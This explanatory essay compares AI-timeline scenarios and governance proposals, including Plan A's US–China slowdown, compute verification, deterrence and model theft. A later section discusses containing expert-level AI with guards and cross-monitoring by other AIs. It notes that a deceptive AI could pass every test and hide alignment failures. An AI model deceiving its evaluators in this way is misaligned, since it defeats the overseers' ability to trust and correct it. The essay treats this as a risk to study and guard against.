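*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the effects on everything outside AI research. It argues that AI able to replace much of human research labour could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. The argument doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives, and some of that progress could come before it and some after.

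The history of nuclear weapons illustrates such a pace. Scientists discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. At ten times the pace, the same work would have taken eight months. Governments then took almost 23 years to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If technology moved ten times as fast and diplomacy did not, negotiations of that length would span about 230 years' worth of technological progress.

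A century of progress in a decade means ten years of progress in each calendar year. If physical work now takes half of development time, then even if AI did all the thinking instantly, the physical work needed for the same progress would have to take a fifth of the time it does now. AI would therefore have to be very good at choosing experiments, or robots would have to do them much faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments that force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, AI could take power from people, or a small group could take power by controlling the AI. Other challenges include new weapons such as drone swarms, the rights of digital beings, ownership of resources in space, and AI's effect on how well societies understand what is happening to them.

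MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't always leave the challenges AI creates to later AI. Some will arise before superintelligence exists, and some chances to act will close early. For example, a weaker AI could help someone design a bioweapon years before a stronger one could help everyone defend against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore disagree with people who think everything depends on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Those people expect aligned superintelligence to solve all the other problems.

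A longer intermediate period would give societies more time to pass laws and build defences, but they would also face more of the challenges without a superintelligence to help them.

### AI 2040: a period that governments prolong

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The group calls this Plan A.

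Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains the story's main steps. He wrote a small part of it.

- **Late 2020s:** The two governments become alarmed at how fast AI is improving. They agree to track almost all AI chips and move them to data centres that each side can inspect.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies train stronger AI under a shared limit on its abilities, which both countries raise at the same time.
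- **Mid-2030s:** Development stops at about the level of the best human experts. Millions to billions of copies work on alignment and on many other problems.
- **2040:** Once researchers are very confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The deal makes the last stage, from TED-AI to superintelligence, about 30 times as long. An unofficial *Executive summary* quotes the scenario as allowing only two months for this stage by default. With a pause from about 2035 to 2040, it takes around five years.

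In the story discussed in Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the US economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Countries later agree not to let their economies more than double in a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" gives everyone an income.

Some of these details are hard to reconcile. According to Alexander, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, a 64-fold increase. An economy that doubles each year grows only fourfold in two years, so the figure depends heavily on the adjustment for falling prices. Alexander also suggests that Plan A could deliver a cancer cure by 2035. At the pace of the lung drug rentosertib, a project that started in January 2030 would reach approval in mid-2035 at the earliest. Patients could get the cure by then only if weaker AI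 had already found it or regulators accepted less evidence.

The story also assumes that the United States makes only good choices while other countries behave realistically, so it tests whether the plan would work if the United States adopted it. The authors put the chance of the world adopting something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if that happens. Together, these imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

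### A full stop or a stall

Some proposals would stop AI at a lower level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risks. People could keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

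The AI Futures Project includes a similar option, Plan S, and isn't sure that its own plan is better. It mainly worries that a full stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade, and that the race to superintelligence would then resume under worse conditions. Arms control treaties partly support this worry. Alexander notes that START and its successor lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

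AI progress could also stall without a treaty, as in CFG's AI winter scenario. If that happened after AGI, the intermediate period would last at least as long as the stall.

AI would change the world less in a stall than under Plan A, but still a great deal. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI stayed at today's abilities, it would transform the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did.

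| Scenario | Length of the intermediate period | What sets the length | What AI mainly does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Six to eight months | Research accelerates and nobody slows it down | Improves AI |
| AI 2040 without a deal | Superintelligence in 2030, two months after TED-AI | The same | Improves AI |
| AI 2040 with Plan A | About a decade, including five years at TED-AI | A US–China agreement | Alignment research and most paid work |
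| Full stop | As long as the treaty lasts | A ban on stronger AI | Today's kinds of work, more widely |
| AI winter after AGI | At least as long as the stall | Lack of technical progress | Today's kinds of work, more cheaply |
| Forethought's accelerated decade | No fixed length | How soon superintelligence follows automated research | Research in every field |

### Calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026

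In November 2026, prolonging the period came to seem more urgent to people who had recently moved their forecasts earlier. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, because they thought companies were not on track to align an SAR. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano asked for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz himself had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if a company built it in 2027.

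There is less agreement on what to do first. Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He suggests, among other things, making AI companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. Suppose a company now uses 60% of its compute for research. The rule would cut its research compute to a third, but if its total compute grows 3.75-fold a year, its research compute will return to the old level in ten months. Such a rule would not delay superintelligence for long unless something also limited the growth of compute.

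Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the political obstacles to Plan A, including a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China. The authors also expect strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose power under the plan. Kokotajlo told Axios that a good policy is worth recommending even to people who probably won't listen.

### What governments would have to verify

Plan A is designed for two governments that don't trust each other. Each must be able to check where the other's chips are, what those chips are doing, and what the researchers are learning.

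Counting chips is the easiest part. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. Around 99% of the computing power that matters is in large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and inspections.

Checking what the chips do is harder. Inspectors would have to tell whether they are running a finished model or training a new one, without reading customers' private conversations. Alexander says the monitoring technology needs another one to two years of development. Kokotajlo estimates that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* encourages work on kits that limit existing data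 centres to running finished models, and on ways to audit AI without exposing private data.

This timetable is a problem for anyone who expects an SAR in 2027. If the technology takes one to two years from July 2026, it will be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A pause that starts sooner would need cruder methods, such as switching off large training clusters while inspectors watch.

Under the plan, companies would make their research public by publishing their algorithms and letting outsiders examine their models, but they would not release the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Other companies could then catch up, and it would be hard to give an AI a hidden loyalty. People would still have to judge the results, since an unexplained jump in a data centre's power use might mean cheating or a faulty meter.

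The remaining 1.5% of chips could support a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. That estimate may be too long, because the secret project could use every published algorithm, and at recent growth rates, 1.5% of the world's AI computing power is about what the whole world had three years earlier. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges substantial uncertainty and says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

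### What happens if the deal breaks down

Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres during the pause. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that this would make the end of the pause much more dangerous. He compares the chips to dry wood piled inside a city with a fire outside the gates.

From the AI Futures Project's figures, he calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The group also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown $c$-fold, the explosion is therefore

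$$5^{\log_{10} c}$$

times as fast.

| Year the deal breaks down | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 625 times | 14 hours |

The last row is hard to take literally, given how long it takes to train and test each new AI. But even an explosion that took two weeks would leave governments almost no time to respond. A country that feared that its rival might start one would be tempted to start its own first.

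The AI Futures Project's answer is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China can reach them, and China builds its own in Canada. If either side breaks the deal, both lose their new computers, and AI progress returns to roughly its earlier pace.

Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating quickly enough, destroy the computers in time, or choose to destroy them at all, and the last of these worries him most. Nuclear deterrence works because each country expects to suffer if it attacks, but here the same fear would protect the cheater. Suppose America secretly breaks the deal in 2040. If China destroyed America's new data centres, America would destroy China's. Both countries would be left with the older chips they had stored, of which America has ten times as many. America had less than twice as much compute as China before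 the attacks, so China would weaken its own position by carrying out its threat. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy.

Davidson leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories instead, and letting software improve slowly. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that heavy restrictions on compute could by themselves add 15 to 30 years. This is roughly consistent with the past decade's growth rates. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would take 10.5 years to grow 100,000-fold. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year for lack of large experiments, it would take 28 years. Both times would be much shorter if AI had already taken over the research, so a limit on chips works best if governments impose it early.

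Davidson's alternative also has drawbacks. Secret projects can copy better software more easily than they can obtain chips. New algorithms might also make AI's reasoning impossible to follow, whereas larger models can reason in words people can read. But he points out that governments can lift a limit on chips later, while it would be very hard to persuade them to destroy valuable data centres.

Another reader objected that limits on data centres won't help if someone publishes an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research instead. Kokotajlo replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy also wouldn't stop the two governments from using such an algorithm if each government's inspectors had learned about it in the other's laboratories.

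### Competition and stolen models

The usual objection to an American slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese companies' progress depends largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China too. This is partly convincing. Chinese developers only a few months behind could catch up with a paused American model fairly soon, but they would then have to find further improvements themselves. American companies that paused briefly on their own would therefore lose much of their lead but not necessarily fall behind.

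The risk of theft also makes racing less attractive. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy a three-terabyte model in less than two hours by taking about 4% of it from each of 25 servers. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that if a company trains an SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. An American company could therefore pay for most of the research and gain only a short lead.

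Plan A would make AI models harder to steal by limiting how much data can leave a data centre, so that copying a model over the network would take decades. For a three-terabyte model and a copying time of 20 years, the limit would be just under five kilobytes, or about 800 words, a second. That might be enough for a research site, but not for one serving millions of customers. Larger models would allow more traffic, though probably not enough for AI that does most of a country's work.

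The plan also gives China much of what it might otherwise steal. Davidson objects that China would have nearly as much compute as the US and would learn all the published algorithms, so it would be in a much stronger position if the deal failed. He considers this a serious drawback but not a decisive one, because he thinks Plan A's reduction in the risk of AI taking over is much larger.

### Benefits that a delay would postpone

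Every year of delay postpones whatever superintelligence could do for people who are ill or poor. Semafor reports that AI accelerationists, who want faster development, have already criticised Plan A. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits.

The benefits lost in a pause depend on how capable AI is when progress stops. Under Plan A, billions of expert-level AIs would still do research, so people would get many of the benefits years before superintelligence. Stopping at today's level would give up much more. The loss would be smaller in both cases if trials and construction are slow, because they would delay some of the benefits anyway.

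Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. If an unrestrained race has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a ten-year delay that cuts the chance to 15% is easy to justify. If the risk is 2% and the delay barely changes it, the lost cures could matter more. Davidson makes a related point about Plan A's stockpile of chips. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is coming anyway, and will almost certainly end in extinction, has little to lose from making it faster. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, the stockpile could create a new danger.

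### Using the period to make AI safer

The main reason to prolong the period is that AI could help with the problems superintelligence would bring. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade by themselves. He finds it plausible that they could do so in a few years with the help of a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people.

Alexander's proposal depends on AI that is useful enough to do the research but weak enough for people to control. Guards would search everyone who enters or leaves the data centres, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch each system's work. He accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, but he thinks it could contain AI at the level of top human experts. Researchers would first try to make these systems trustworthy enough to do honest research, and only then rely on them for the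 harder problem.

Billions of researchers may help less than one would expect. AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, but Kokotajlo himself says that some alignment failures would stay hidden until it was too late to fix them. An AI that wanted to deceive people could behave well in every test. More researchers can produce more ideas for detecting this, but people still need a way to tell which ideas work. They could start by testing them on failures created on purpose, where they know the right answer, though methods that catch those might miss one that arose naturally.

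AI has more immediate uses in defence. It can already find and fix security flaws, and Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries rule out some of these flaws altogether. In Plan A, AI also gives voters and politicians forecasts and advice in the mid-2030s, which helps them agree on policies that once seemed impossible. The advice would be useful only if people had good reason to trust it. An AI that is good at explaining a policy may be equally good at persuading people to accept a bad one, which is one reason the plan requires companies to reveal how they train their models.

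A common objection to all these uses is that the ability to help and the ability to harm may arrive together. An AI that can find flaws in software can also exploit them, and one that understands a disease well enough to cure it might be able to design a worse one. In Davidson's example from Plan A, governments would want AI to look for weaknesses in the systems that detect cheating, but a country that wanted to cheat could use AI to do the same. He suggests training AI everywhere to refuse such requests, but admits this is difficult because people who want to strengthen the systems also need to study their weaknesses.

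People can influence which abilities arrive first and who gets to use them. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's, and says the opposite order would be much better for the world. If companies put more of their effort into AI for securing software, monitoring data centres and detecting new diseases, those tools could be ready before AI that can build its own successor.
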